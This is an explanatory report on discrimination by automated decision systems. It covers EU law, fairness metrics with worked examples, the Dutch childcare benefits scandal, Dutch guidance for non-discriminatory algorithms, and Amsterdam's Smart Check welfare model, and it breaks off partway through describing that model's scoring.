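# Anti-discrimination by design in algorithmic decision systems

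## How automated decisions discriminate, and who may act against it

An algorithmic decision system is software that uses data to make decisions about people or to support the officials and employees who make them. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and public authorities to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Some systems follow fixed rules their developers wrote. Others contain a trained model, a set of statistical patterns that a computer extracted from past cases and that the organisation applies to new people.

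Automated decision systems can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it. The law forbids unjustified unequal treatment based on certain traits, such as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability, which lawyers call protected characteristics. Anti-discrimination by design means setting fairness objectives during a system's development and supporting them with testing, disclosure, audits and supervision.

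*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe (the continent's human rights organisation, separate from the EU), finds that many of the risks are similar whether a decision is fully automated or an employee makes it with a computer's advice. People tend to take that advice as rational, may lack the time or skill to question it, and can play down their own responsibility by following it.

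### From a target to a decision

Developers of software that sorts job applications must first choose a target, the thing the software should predict. No database records who is a "good employee", so they have to pick something measurable. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, uses punctuality as the example. If poorer employees live further out and depend on unreliable transport, they will be late more often. If people with an immigrant background are also poorer on average, a model that predicts punctuality will give them lower scores however well they do the job.

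Discrimination can also enter through the labels, the recorded outcomes that determine which past cases the computer treats as successes. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort its applicants and modelled it on the decisions of its earlier selectors. Those selectors had favoured men and people without an immigrant background, and the program did the same.

The data can mislead even when every entry is accurate. If police stop people in one neighbourhood more often, their records will contain more crime from that neighbourhood. If they then use those records to forecast crime, they will send more officers there and record still more. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) also note in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* that developers use arrests as training labels because nobody measures crime itself. More data helps when a dataset contains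 too few people from some group, but it doesn't make arrests a better measure of crime.

Developers also choose the features, which are the facts about each person that the model may use. An employer that looks for degrees from famous and expensive universities will disadvantage any ethnic group whose members rarely attend them.

Most models then produce a score, and somebody has to set a cut-off. If biased labels lower women's scores by three points out of a hundred and an employer interviews everyone above 70, a woman who would otherwise have scored 90 still gets an interview, but one who would have scored 72 does not. The harm from a given bias therefore depends on how many people score near the cut-off, which the employer may well have chosen only to fit the number of interviews it can hold.

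How staff use a score matters too. The Dutch tax administration used a risk model for childcare benefits that included Dutch citizenship as a factor, and a higher score made it more likely that an employee would examine the claim by hand. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) recount in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that the Dutch data protection authority treated this extra scrutiny as a disadvantage in itself. The administration wrongly accused parents of fraud over the course of a decade, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

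### Why deleting the characteristic is not enough

An obvious remedy is to delete sex or ethnic origin from the data. It usually fails because of proxies, permitted variables that carry information about a protected characteristic. A bank that never records ethnic origin may find that people in one postcode often default and refuse loans there; if the postcode is home mainly to one ethnic group, that group bears the refusals. Computer scientists speak of "redundant encodings", meaning that several other variables hold the same information. One 2009 study predicted the sexual orientation of male Facebook users from the share of their friends who identified as gay. Amazon's experimental tool for sorting CVs did not need a column for sex either: it marked down applicants who mentioned a women's chess team or a women's college. (Amazon says it never used the tool.)

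Deleting the proxies as well is difficult because some of them do predict the target. Hacker, in *From Algorithmic Discrimination to Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes two situations that call for different treatment. Correcting biased training data generally makes predictions more accurate, while removing a proxy that does predict performance, such as a long commute, makes them less accurate. Outsiders, and often the developers themselves, have difficulty telling which situation they are dealing with. A developer who reports that a fairness measure lowered accuracy by three points may have measured accuracy against biased labels.

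### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, without being able to justify it. The nearest US term for indirect discrimination is "disparate impact". Neither form requires intent in EU law, but the US counterpart of direct discrimination does.

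In *Kalliri*, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a requirement that police applicants be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule applied to everyone alike, so it was not direct discrimination, but it fell under indirect discrimination because it excluded far more women than men. Some proxies are so closely tied to a protected characteristic that the Court treats their use as direct discrimination. In *Dekker*, it held that refusing someone because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy and sex are inseparably linked. In *Jyske Finans*, where a lender made extra identity checks on customers born outside the EU, it found no such link between country of birth and ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues consider the Court's line between the two forms inconsistent and point out that a tool like Amazon's could fall on either side of it. A women's college is hardly a neutral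 criterion, which favours treating such a tool as direct discrimination.

The classification matters because the law allows only a few narrow exceptions for direct discrimination, while the user of an indirectly discriminatory rule may try to justify it. They must show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, an employer's model might give lower scores to applicants with long commutes, most of whom belong to one ethnic minority. Wanting staff who perform well is a legitimate aim. Using commuting distance is appropriate only if it helps to find such staff, and necessary only if no less discriminatory method would serve equally well. Asking about available working hours might be such a method. A court would then weigh the harm to the group against the importance of the aim, case by case.

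No number settles the matter in the EU. In *Seymour-Smith* the Court looked at a rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy, and did not think the women's share considerably smaller. It seldom relies on statistics at all. US agencies have had a rule of thumb since 1978, the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's is evidence of discrimination. Kirat and colleagues give the example of a firm that hires 50% of male applicants and 20% of female ones: the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.4. (For the rule in *Seymour-Smith* the same division gives 0.89.)

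Discrimination claims against software tend to fail for lack of proof. A claimant must first present enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, after which the burden of proof shifts to the other side. Someone refused by a bank's website knows about their own refusal, but not how many other women or men the bank refused. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) observes in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that the bank may not know either, since indirect discrimination can stay hidden from the organisation as well. If a case does reach court, the firm can cite its model's accuracy as justification. Hacker objects that the victim must then prove the model wrong, which requires access to the data and the algorithm.

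The EU's equality directives do not cover every kind of unfair treatment. Income and social background are not protected characteristics, and in access to goods and services the directives cover only sex and ethnic origin.

### Measuring unequal treatment

Anyone who has the data needs a way to measure discrimination, and the usual starting point is the confusion matrix. It sorts cases by whether the system flagged someone and whether it should have. For example, an authority might use software to flag benefit claims for investigation, with 1,000 claimants in each of two groups. In Group L, 20% of claims contain an error, and in Group H, 40% do. Statisticians call this share the base rate.

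| | Group L | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 200 | 400 |
| Faulty claims that the system flags (true positives) | 120 | 240 |
| Faulty claims that it misses (false negatives) | 80 | 160 |
| Correct claims that it flags (false positives) | 30 | 60 |
| Correct claims that it leaves alone (true negatives) | 770 | 540 |
| True positive rate: flagged share of the faulty claims | 60% | 60% |
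| Positive predictive value: faulty share of the flagged claims | 80% | 80% |
| False discovery rate: correct share of the flagged claims | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate: flagged share of the correct claims | 3.75% | 10% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people in the whole group | 3% | 6% |
| Selection rate: everyone flagged, as a share of the group | 15% | 30% |

The system looks fair to an official who opens a flagged file, because four in five flags are correct in both groups. But one in ten honest people in Group H is flagged, compared with fewer than one in 25 in Group L. The size of the gap depends on the measure. The false positive share, which counts wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group, is twice as high in Group H. The false positive rate, which counts them as a share of honest people only, is more than two and a half times as high. The system also fails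 statistical parity, which requires selecting the same share of each group, with an impact ratio of 0.5.

These figures follow from one another. Write p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and PPV for the positive predictive value. The system rightly flags p × TPR of a group. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p turns that into a share of the honest people:

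FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For Group L this is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 3.75%. For Group H only the first factor changes, to two thirds, and the result is 10%.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a US tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, which came from a Florida county, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

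Here is what the identity proves. If base rates differ, and the system flags some people rightly and some wrongly, then the positive predictive value, the true positive rate and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups. Any two of them can be. The authority could hold the true and false positive rates at Group L's level in both groups, and the predictive value for Group H would rise to about 91%. Or it could keep the predictive value at 80% and bring Group H's false positive rate down to 3.75%, in which case it would catch only 22.5% of that group's faulty claims. Other measures collide as well. Barocas and colleagues, whose result *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises, showed that statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict in every pairing when base rates differ. (Calibration means that a score of 0.7 stands for a 70% chance in every group.)

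Improving one measure does not have to worsen another. Suppose the authority gets better data and raises the predictive value from 80% to 90% in both groups, with the true positive rate unchanged. The false positive rates fall to about 1.7% and 4.4%. The gap between the groups shrinks from more than six percentage points to less than three, and no other measure in the table gets worse.

The proof also does not cover near-equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences between groups. Through analysis and tests on five real datasets, they found many models that came close to equality on all three measures at once, even with moderately different base rates. There were often more such models when the organisation could select only a few people. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites similar findings on 18 datasets. How reassuring these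 findings are depends on how large a difference is allowed. Bell and colleagues suggest that a difference in false positive rates of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. With a limit of 10 points, the authority above would pass even though it suspects honest people in one group nearly three times as often as in the other.

So someone has to choose a fairness measure, and the choice depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while equal false positive rates matter most for detention, where an error locks up someone who would not have offended. Weerts and colleagues point out that equalising error rates assumes the recorded outcomes are a fair basis for treating groups differently. People who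 choose statistical parity reject that assumption, either because they distrust the records or because they think the records reflect an injustice that a new system should not repeat. The base rates in the formula come from the same records, so if investigators used to look harder at Group H, some of its 40% is a result of that scrutiny.

### Three places to intervene

Developers can change the data, the training objective or the output. Before training, they can reweight the data, which changes how much each past case counts so that the trained model treats groups more alike, or relabel borderline cases until the groups have equal base rates. Changes to the data can appear to reduce disparity more than they do. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a test by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data seemed to reach parity on the traditional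 measures. Data from an audit study, an experiment that compares how employers treat matched applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

The training objective is the quantity that the computer minimises, normally the average error over everybody, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Developers can add a penalty for unequal treatment, or minimise the error of whichever group has the highest error. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an artificial example in which ordinary training classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly. Minimising the worst group's error changed these figures to 83% and 82%.

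Changes to the output adjust the model's decisions but not the model itself, typically by setting a separate cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, equal to the first group's. If a flag means an investigation, the method achieves equality by investigating more innocent people in the second group, without helping the first. Where a valid point of comparison exists, the Court of Justice has rejected such levelling down and requires that the disadvantaged group receive what the favoured group already has. Separate cut-offs also use the protected characteristic openly, and Weerts and colleagues compare them to hiring quotas, which the Court has accepted only in flexible form. All three kinds of change usually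 need data on who belongs to which group, and EU law restricts the use of the most sensitive data, such as ethnic origin and health.

### Who can see, and who must answer

Two kinds of public authority can take up a case in Europe. A data protection authority independently enforces data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It can enter premises, carry out audits, and order an organisation to hand over information and give access to its systems. Fines for breaching the GDPR can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover. An equality body helps victims of discrimination, investigates, and in some countries rules on cases. In a 2022 interim judgment, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that a student had raised a presumption of discrimination after exam software repeatedly failed to recognise her face, seemingly because of her dark skin, so her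 university had to prove that it had not broken the law.

An equality body can also find that an automated system does not unlawfully discriminate, as Denmark's board of equal treatment did in 2022 with a tool that used information on jobseekers' "non-Western origin" to predict long-term unemployment. Dataetisk Råd's *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), a statement from the Danish data ethics council, cites the case as a sign that a lawful system is not necessarily ethically defensible. Because equality bodies know discrimination law and data protection authorities can inspect the systems, several proposals would have them work together.

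The GDPR gives data protection authorities two grounds for acting against discriminatory automated decisions. One is Article 35, which requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. In the assessment, the organisation analyses what could go wrong, including discrimination. The assessment is always required for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

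Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, in principle, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still take them if the person has explicitly consented, if a contract requires it or if a law authorises it. With consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. Organisations must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "solely" leaves a gap, because the rule doesn't apply if, for example, a bank employee really considers the software's recommendation before deciding. The Court of Justice narrowed that gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, under which a credit agency's score can itself count as the decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

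The European Commission proposed that Article 22 should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a paper from EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a first compromise draft among the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree its own in February. The current Article 22 applies until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

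Transparency and accountability are easily confused. Transparency concerns who can see what. A refused applicant may see a privacy notice, an auditor may see the model, and the public may see a table of results. Accountability concerns who must answer for the outcome, to whom, and with what consequences. A company can publish its selection rates for every group even if nobody has the power to make it change them. A regulator can inspect a system in confidence and fine its owner while the people affected learn very little. For years, Dutch parents who asked for their childcare benefit files had neither transparency nor accountability. They received page after page of blacked-out text.

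### From privacy by design to equality by design

The phrase "by design" comes from privacy. Engineers and regulators had long argued that organisations should build data protection into their systems from the start, and Article 25 of the GDPR made this a legal duty. The duty applies both when an organisation decides how to process personal data and while it processes the data.

Hacker (2018), in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence*, extended the idea to discrimination under the name "equal protection by design". Hacker argued that anti-discrimination law has the right concepts but leaves enforcement largely to victims, who cannot see the evidence, while data protection authorities can obtain it. The paper therefore proposed treating algorithmic discrimination as a breach of the GDPR's principle of fair processing. Regulators could then look for discrimination through audits and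 impact assessments, and developers could use computer science methods to reduce it in the data and code before the system decides about anyone.

Hacker left the hard normative choices about what equality requires to the law, and did not expect the technology to settle them. Developers can make the authority's software equally reliable for both groups, or equally unlikely to accuse honest claimants in either group, but they cannot work out from the formula which of these an honest claimant in Group H is entitled to.

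## The Dutch handbook and standard for non-discriminatory algorithms

Before the childcare benefits scandal, social security fraud had been a prominent theme in Dutch politics since the 1980s, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) recounts, and in 2013 the tax administration introduced a risk model to catch it early. In 2020, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, Dutch officials conceded that institutional racism had played a major role in the scandal. Haitsma (2023), in *The Murky Waters of Algorithmic Profiling*, studied the scandal and interviewed experts, and attributed the discrimination to unaddressed risks at one stage of the system's life interacting with risks from other stages, rather than to a single cause.

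In a policy letter of October 2019, before the affair brought down the government, the interior ministry promised to investigate how developers could build human rights into AI systems, starting with non-discrimination. It then commissioned a handbook from researchers at Tilburg University, Eindhoven University of Technology and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who worked with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The handbook, *Non-discriminatie by design* (van der Sloot, Keymolen and colleagues, 2021), was finished in January 2021, and the ministry published it in June.

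Dozens of guidelines on AI and discrimination already existed before the handbook. In the research report behind it, which has the same title, van der Sloot and colleagues suggest several reasons why these had so little effect. Lawyers and policymakers had written most of them, in language that engineers found hard to use, and few translated general principles into design choices. Discrimination law is also mainly concerned with a decision and its grounds, whereas preventing discrimination by software depends mostly on the work that comes before the decision. The handbook tries to turn the test that courts apply afterwards into standards of care for that earlier work.

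Tilburg University's *Handbook on non-discriminating algorithms* lists ten rules:

1. Involve the people the system will affect from the start.
2. Think twice, and first investigate whether the organisation can reach its goal without an algorithm.
3. Pay attention to context, with a person who checks whether the results make sense and a team of varied backgrounds.
4. Check the data for bias.
5. Set a clear objective, with success criteria and acceptable margins of error.
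6. Monitor the system permanently, because it can become biased after launch.
7. Bring in external experts for the evaluation, since organisations are seldom neutral about systems they have paid for.
8. Check for indirect bias through variables such as postcode.
9. Check whether there is a good reason for each distinction the system makes.
10. Document everything, in a form that citizens, auditors and regulators can understand.

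Under the fifth rule, the organisation should in principle discontinue a system that has not met its success criteria a year after launch.

### Six phases and one municipality

The handbook is 69 pages long and follows the phases of CRISP-DM, a common process model for data projects. It is meant for the project leader, who brings together the technical experts, data analysts, lawyers, data protection officer, domain experts and representatives of the people affected. In each phase they discuss a list of questions and work through separate legal, technical and organisational checks. They can return to an earlier phase at any point. A public body that buys its software can put the same questions to the bidders.

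The handbook's own examples concern job applications, police patrols and cancer scans. A case closer to the scandal would be a municipality with 5,000 welfare claimants and enough staff to check 400 of them a year for errors. It wants software to choose the 400. (Amsterdam has tried to build a system of this kind.)

In the first phase, problem definition, the team asks what the problem is and whether solving it requires AI. For example, most errors may come from one confusing question on the claim form, in which case rewriting the form would achieve more than any software. If the team carries on, its lawyers check whether the purpose or the selection criteria touch on a protected characteristic. They also carry out an impact assessment and consult the data protection authority if high privacy risks remain. The technical members have to justify the target variable. "Error found in an earlier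 check" is measurable, but it is only a proxy for actual error, and it may be a worse proxy for some groups than for others.

The team also sets its success criteria now, before seeing any results. It decides what shares of false positives and false negatives are acceptable, which definition of fairness it will use and why, and when the system must meet these criteria. If inspectors currently find errors in 20% of the claims they check, the municipality might aim for 30% within a year. The project leader records who is responsible for what, when the project will stop and how the municipality will withdraw from it.

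Data collection comes next. The lawyers establish whether the municipality may reuse its welfare files and whether it has grounds to process data on health or ethnic origin. The analysts compare the share of recorded errors across groups and look for groups with too few cases. If inspectors acted on tip-offs, the files may contain many claimants from one neighbourhood and few from the others. The municipality could then check a random sample of claimants to get better data, or go back and redefine the problem. It records how it obtained each dataset, including those from third parties.

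In the third phase, data preparation, the team decides which data to keep, how to combine them and how to label them. Combining two neutral databases can produce a strongly biased one, so the lawyers examine each combination again. Someone has to explain in writing why each variable was included or excluded. For labels, one of the handbook's questions is whether the people affected would label the data in the same way. For example, a claimant who sent in a payslip late would probably object to getting the same "error" label as one who hid a second income.

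Then the developers build and compare models. The handbook warns that a correlation often cannot legally justify a decision about an individual, and that the law almost always forbids opaque deep-learning systems from taking decisions that considerably affect citizens. It recommends the simplest model that performs well enough. If a short formula and a complicated model both meet the municipality's criteria, the municipality uses the formula, which its staff can explain. The team tests the model for effectiveness, fairness under its chosen definition and both kinds of error, then tries a different fairness definition to see what changes. It asks an independent group of experts for a second opinion and documents the model and the test results, for example on a model card, a short standard description of what a model does and how well.

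Implementation begins with a limited trial. The municipality might choose one district that resembles the whole town, tell claimants there in advance, and consult them and outside experts about the results. It must tell claimants that they can obtain information about the algorithm, add facts to their file and contest a decision. If the model treats protected groups significantly differently, a lawyer has to judge whether the difference is justified. A complaints procedure must be in place before the wider launch. Afterwards, analysts keep monitoring the population of claimants, because the model may no longer suit it if it changes.

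The last phase is evaluation, which in practice never ends. The team measures the system against the criteria from the first phase, and the handbook recommends second opinions from an outside lawyer, data analyst and business specialist. If only 25% of the checked claims contained an error after a year, the municipality would miss its 30% target and have to stop the project, temporarily or permanently. In the handbook's cancer example, the hospital stops immediately if the system misses more cases than doctors do.

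A team can answer all of the handbook's questions and still answer them badly. The first phase includes a warning that arrests are only a stand-in for crime, yet the handbook's police example measures success by the number of arrests and police stops. Van der Sloot and colleagues call the examples illustrations, not best practices. They also say that a team that follows all the principles may still produce a discriminatory outcome, so someone has to test the decisions afterwards. Whoever does this needs access to the documents, but the handbook only recommends publishing them where possible.

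### What the agencies did with the handbook

In October 2021, the Dutch parliament asked the government to find out after a year how well public bodies knew the handbook and whether they followed it. For *Bekendheid, toepasbaarheid en toegevoegde waarde handreiking 'non-discriminatie by design'*, the government's internal auditor, Auditdienst Rijk (2023), interviewed one or two employees at each of eight agencies, including the tax administration, the benefits service, the police and the agencies for student finance and employee insurance.

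None of the interviewees used the handbook explicitly when developing algorithms, though several said their organisations had put parts of it into their own policies. They valued its practical examples and its division into legal, technical and organisational questions. But data scientists found it too general because it required them to check whether an algorithm discriminated without explaining how. Others found it too long to apply to every small project, and some wanted to know who was supposed to do what. Several said that policymakers, not developers, should decide which distinctions are acceptable.

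The ministry had done little to help beyond giving presentations and putting the handbook on government websites. It had no plan for introducing the handbook, and it was unclear who in the ministry was responsible for it. Auditdienst Rijk found no contact point for questions, and some of the links in the handbook no longer worked.

These findings rest on a few people's impressions and do not reveal whether any agency's systems discriminate. They do show that agencies no longer lacked guidance documents. TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) lists the handbook alongside Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* of 2022 and various practical guides published since 2024. The agencies wanted a single way to navigate these documents, and the ministry has since developed a combined guide, the Algoritmekader. Haitsma's *From Risk Regulation to Risk Governance* examined how the ministry developed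 it and stressed the need to include citizens' perspectives.

*Addressing discrimination in algorithmic profiling*, a later study in the *European Journal of Social Security*, is based on internal documents from two Dutch social security agencies and interviews with 31 people there between September and December 2024. Both agencies look for claims that may be wrong. One uses only simple selection rules and had paused its work on machine learning. The other also uses trained models, which score thousands of clients every month.

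Both agencies took discrimination seriously. They ran data protection impact assessments and had begun to hold separate ethical assessments, although each had completed only one ethical assessment. The second agency also used a longer human rights questionnaire for its trained models. But the agencies' policies on algorithms had been written with trained models in mind, and staff were unsure how they applied to the simple rules. Clients and outside experts took part in assessments of trained models, while only employees assessed rule-based selections. The safeguards therefore depended on the technique, even though a claimant selected for investigation by a simple rule faces the same inspector as one selected by a trained model.

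Staff also had trouble judging the results. One agency tested its selections for nationality, birth or residence abroad, sex and age, but not for ethnicity, because it had no ethnicity data and was not allowed to collect any. An analyst there said "there will always be bias" and did not know how much was unacceptable, so management might have to decide. At the other agency, the data protection officer struggled to track the promised safeguards because there were so many assessments. The researcher had picked these two agencies partly because they were already working on the problem, so other agencies may well do less.

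### The Institute's test for risk profiling

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights gives analysts a firmer answer on when a difference becomes unacceptable. In January 2025 it published a new framework, *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering*, for public bodies and companies that select people for checks based on general characteristics, without any concrete suspicion. It replaced a 2021 version, partly because of new case law, according to the interior ministry's *Beslisnota reactie toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). In one such case, cited in the Institute's *New review framework against discrimination by risk profiling* (2025), a court in 2023 banned the Dutch military police from taking race into account in immigration checks.

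The framework covers race and nationality, and the first of its two steps concerns the selection criteria. If a profile contains skin colour, ethnic background, migration background or a "non-Western"-sounding name, it discriminates directly on grounds of race. This cannot be justified, so the organisation must remove the criterion or drop the profile. Nationality is allowed only if citizenship is relevant to the rule the organisation is enforcing. The Institute also regards fully automated risk profiling as always forbidden, which is stricter than the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR suggest.

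The organisation must then look for proxies. The Institute lists those known from research and case law, including language skills, postcode, income level, household composition, birthplace abroad, a recently issued citizen service number and donations to a mosque. Welfare files consist largely of such facts, so the municipality would probably have to carry out the second step, the justification test, whatever software it chose.

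That test follows the usual legal steps. Most profiles have a legitimate aim, such as enforcing the rules on benefits. To show that the profile serves this aim, the organisation has to measure what random checks find, then try out the profile without imposing any penalties. The profile must find substantially more than the random checks.

Suppose the municipality checks 400 claimants chosen at random and 400 chosen by the software, and finds 80 faulty claims in the first group and 100 in the second. The software appears to be five percentage points better. But with samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is almost six points either way, so the municipality can't rule out that the software is no better than random selection. If the second group had contained 140 faulty claims, the gain of 15 points would be well outside the margin.

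Even then, the municipality would have to show that no reasonable, less harmful method works about as well. The Institute does not accept a small gain or a limited cost saving as proof of necessity. Finally, the municipality asks whether the benefits outweigh the burden on the people it checks and the risk of stigmatising their group. Unless the answer is a clear yes, backed by data, it must assume that the profile discriminates and either switch to random checks or thoroughly revise the criteria. If complaints suggest that people of one ethnic background are selected more often, it has to stop and investigate.

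The framework is firmer than the handbook on the question developers kept asking. The handbook lets a municipality set its own targets and approve software that meets them, while the framework requires it to prove that treating claimants differently is justified at all, with random checks as the standard alternative. In a 2025 letter, the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) urged municipalities to always use the framework when they profile residents. It says the duties in the framework follow from existing law, so organisations that ignore the framework are still bound by them.

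### A technical agreement for simple systems

In the summer of 2026, the Dutch standards body NEN published NTA 8047, a Dutch Technical Agreement on profiling algorithms. Technical agreements are voluntary and cover subjects that have no formal standard yet. TNO, a Dutch research organisation that helped write the agreement, reports in *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) that 35 organisations worked on the text for more than a year, including the tax administration, the interior ministry, universities and civil society groups. The Standardisation Forum and the justice ministry helped fund the work.

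The agreement is intended for systems outside the EU AI Act. Many government algorithms are fixed rules for selecting files and do not count as AI under the Act (Digital Government, *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available*, 2026). The two agencies' own policies had not covered these systems. Systems within the Act will have a separate European standard on bias, which is still in draft. Rules can discriminate without machine learning. Cor Veenman, a researcher at TNO, gives the example of software that flags people who often pay in cash as possible money launderers, although cash is more common in some cultures.

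The 65-page document covers the algorithm's purpose and context, the data and assumptions behind it, testing and monitoring, and transparency and accountability. It includes a method for investigating indirect discrimination. One of its minimum requirements is what Veenman calls demographic parity, also known as statistical parity. If 10% of the population has a migration background, roughly 10% of the people selected should have one too. An organisation that finds a significant deviation must justify it or change its approach.

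The result depends on which population the selection is compared with. Suppose 10% of the municipality's residents have a migration background, but 25% of its welfare claimants do. If the municipality chose 400 claimants to check by lottery, about 100 would have a migration background. A comparison with all residents would lead it to expect only 40 and to mistake a fair lottery for a discriminatory one. The claimants are the right comparison for testing whether the software itself adds a disadvantage.

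Equal selection rates also do not show who is selected wrongly. The software could pick 8% of the claimants in each group and be right about most of them in one group but few in the other. The Institute asked Eindhoven University of Technology whether such fairness measures are enough to test for discrimination in the legal sense. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) reports that the methods have elements in common with the legal tests. Comparing selection rates can show that a group is at a disadvantage, which is where the legal test for indirect discrimination starts, but it cannot show whether the aim justifies the harm.

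The agreement also calls for effectiveness. In Veenman's words, an algorithm "with zero bias that delivers no results also fails its purpose". The municipality's software could easily satisfy parity by choosing claimants at random, but then the municipality would have no reason to use it. Every departure from random selection must therefore be justified by a gain in effectiveness, which is also how the Institute reasons.

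### Voluntary guidance and its critics

NTA 8047 is voluntary, and the handbook's reception shows that voluntary guidance may have little effect. The interior ministry plans pilots to see how the agreement works in practice, and has not yet established which public bodies need to start using it.

Veenman says the aim is for public bodies to use the agreement because it helps them, not because they have to. He adds that several of them helped write it because they had been waiting for it. TNO's article gives two further reasons for a voluntary text. A technical agreement takes less time than a formal standard, so organisations get practical help sooner, and compulsory enforcement is not an option while no specific law covers profiling algorithms outside the AI Act. TNO has an interest here because it offers to help organisations apply the document, but the audit supports the case for providing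 practical help sooner, since data scientists had asked for concrete methods.

The ban on discrimination already applies to a simple rule, so the lack of a specific law matters less than it may seem. But the agency can choose how to test for discrimination and, to a large extent, whether outsiders see the result. A good testing method does little for a claimant who suspects discrimination if the agency never used it or kept the outcome to itself.

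The people whom Auditdienst Rijk interviewed did not want the handbook to become compulsory, because they feared the burden and thought a mandate would frustrate organisations that had already developed their own approach. Although they would have had to do the work themselves, their objection is reasonable against a rule that would apply a 69-page handbook to every government algorithm. It is weaker against a narrower duty. In *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, two members of parliament, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, propose a law that would require a qualitative and a quantitative test only for algorithms that the government uses for risk profiling. *Addressing discrimination in algorithmic profiling* suggests that legislators consider making social security agencies report on how they manage discrimination risks, for simple rules as well as trained models. Agencies could then keep their own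 methods, and courts, regulators and claimants could see whether they had used any.

Some critics think even a compulsory test would be the wrong remedy. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory and that algorithmic fairness offers only an illusion of clarity. On that view, the municipality should give up its plan in the first phase, when the team asks whether it needs the software.

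## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-check model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing software to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate, and in 2023 it tested the software, called Smart Check, on real applicants.

The designers had earlier failures to avoid, including one of the city's own. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that Amsterdam used to assess welfare applicants with a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The article reports an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the welfare-check model and designed tests for it.

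Normally, a caseworker reads each application and refers any that look irregular to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit their home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who now advises the city on welfare policy, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In those cases, Bodaar said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

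The city meant Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than in its existing process. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, since people who receive benefits in error may have to pay them back.

When the software flagged an application, an enforcement employee first checked whether it merited investigation, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. If it did, a colleague investigated, and an employee of another department decided on the application.

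### How the model scored an application

The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode.

They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can take apart to see how it reached a score. It has a separate curve for each feature, showing how many points a given value adds or subtracts. Training builds up these curves in many small steps, each of which corrects part of the remaining error. To score an applicant, the software adds up the points and converts their sum, s, into a number between 0 and 1:

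score = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

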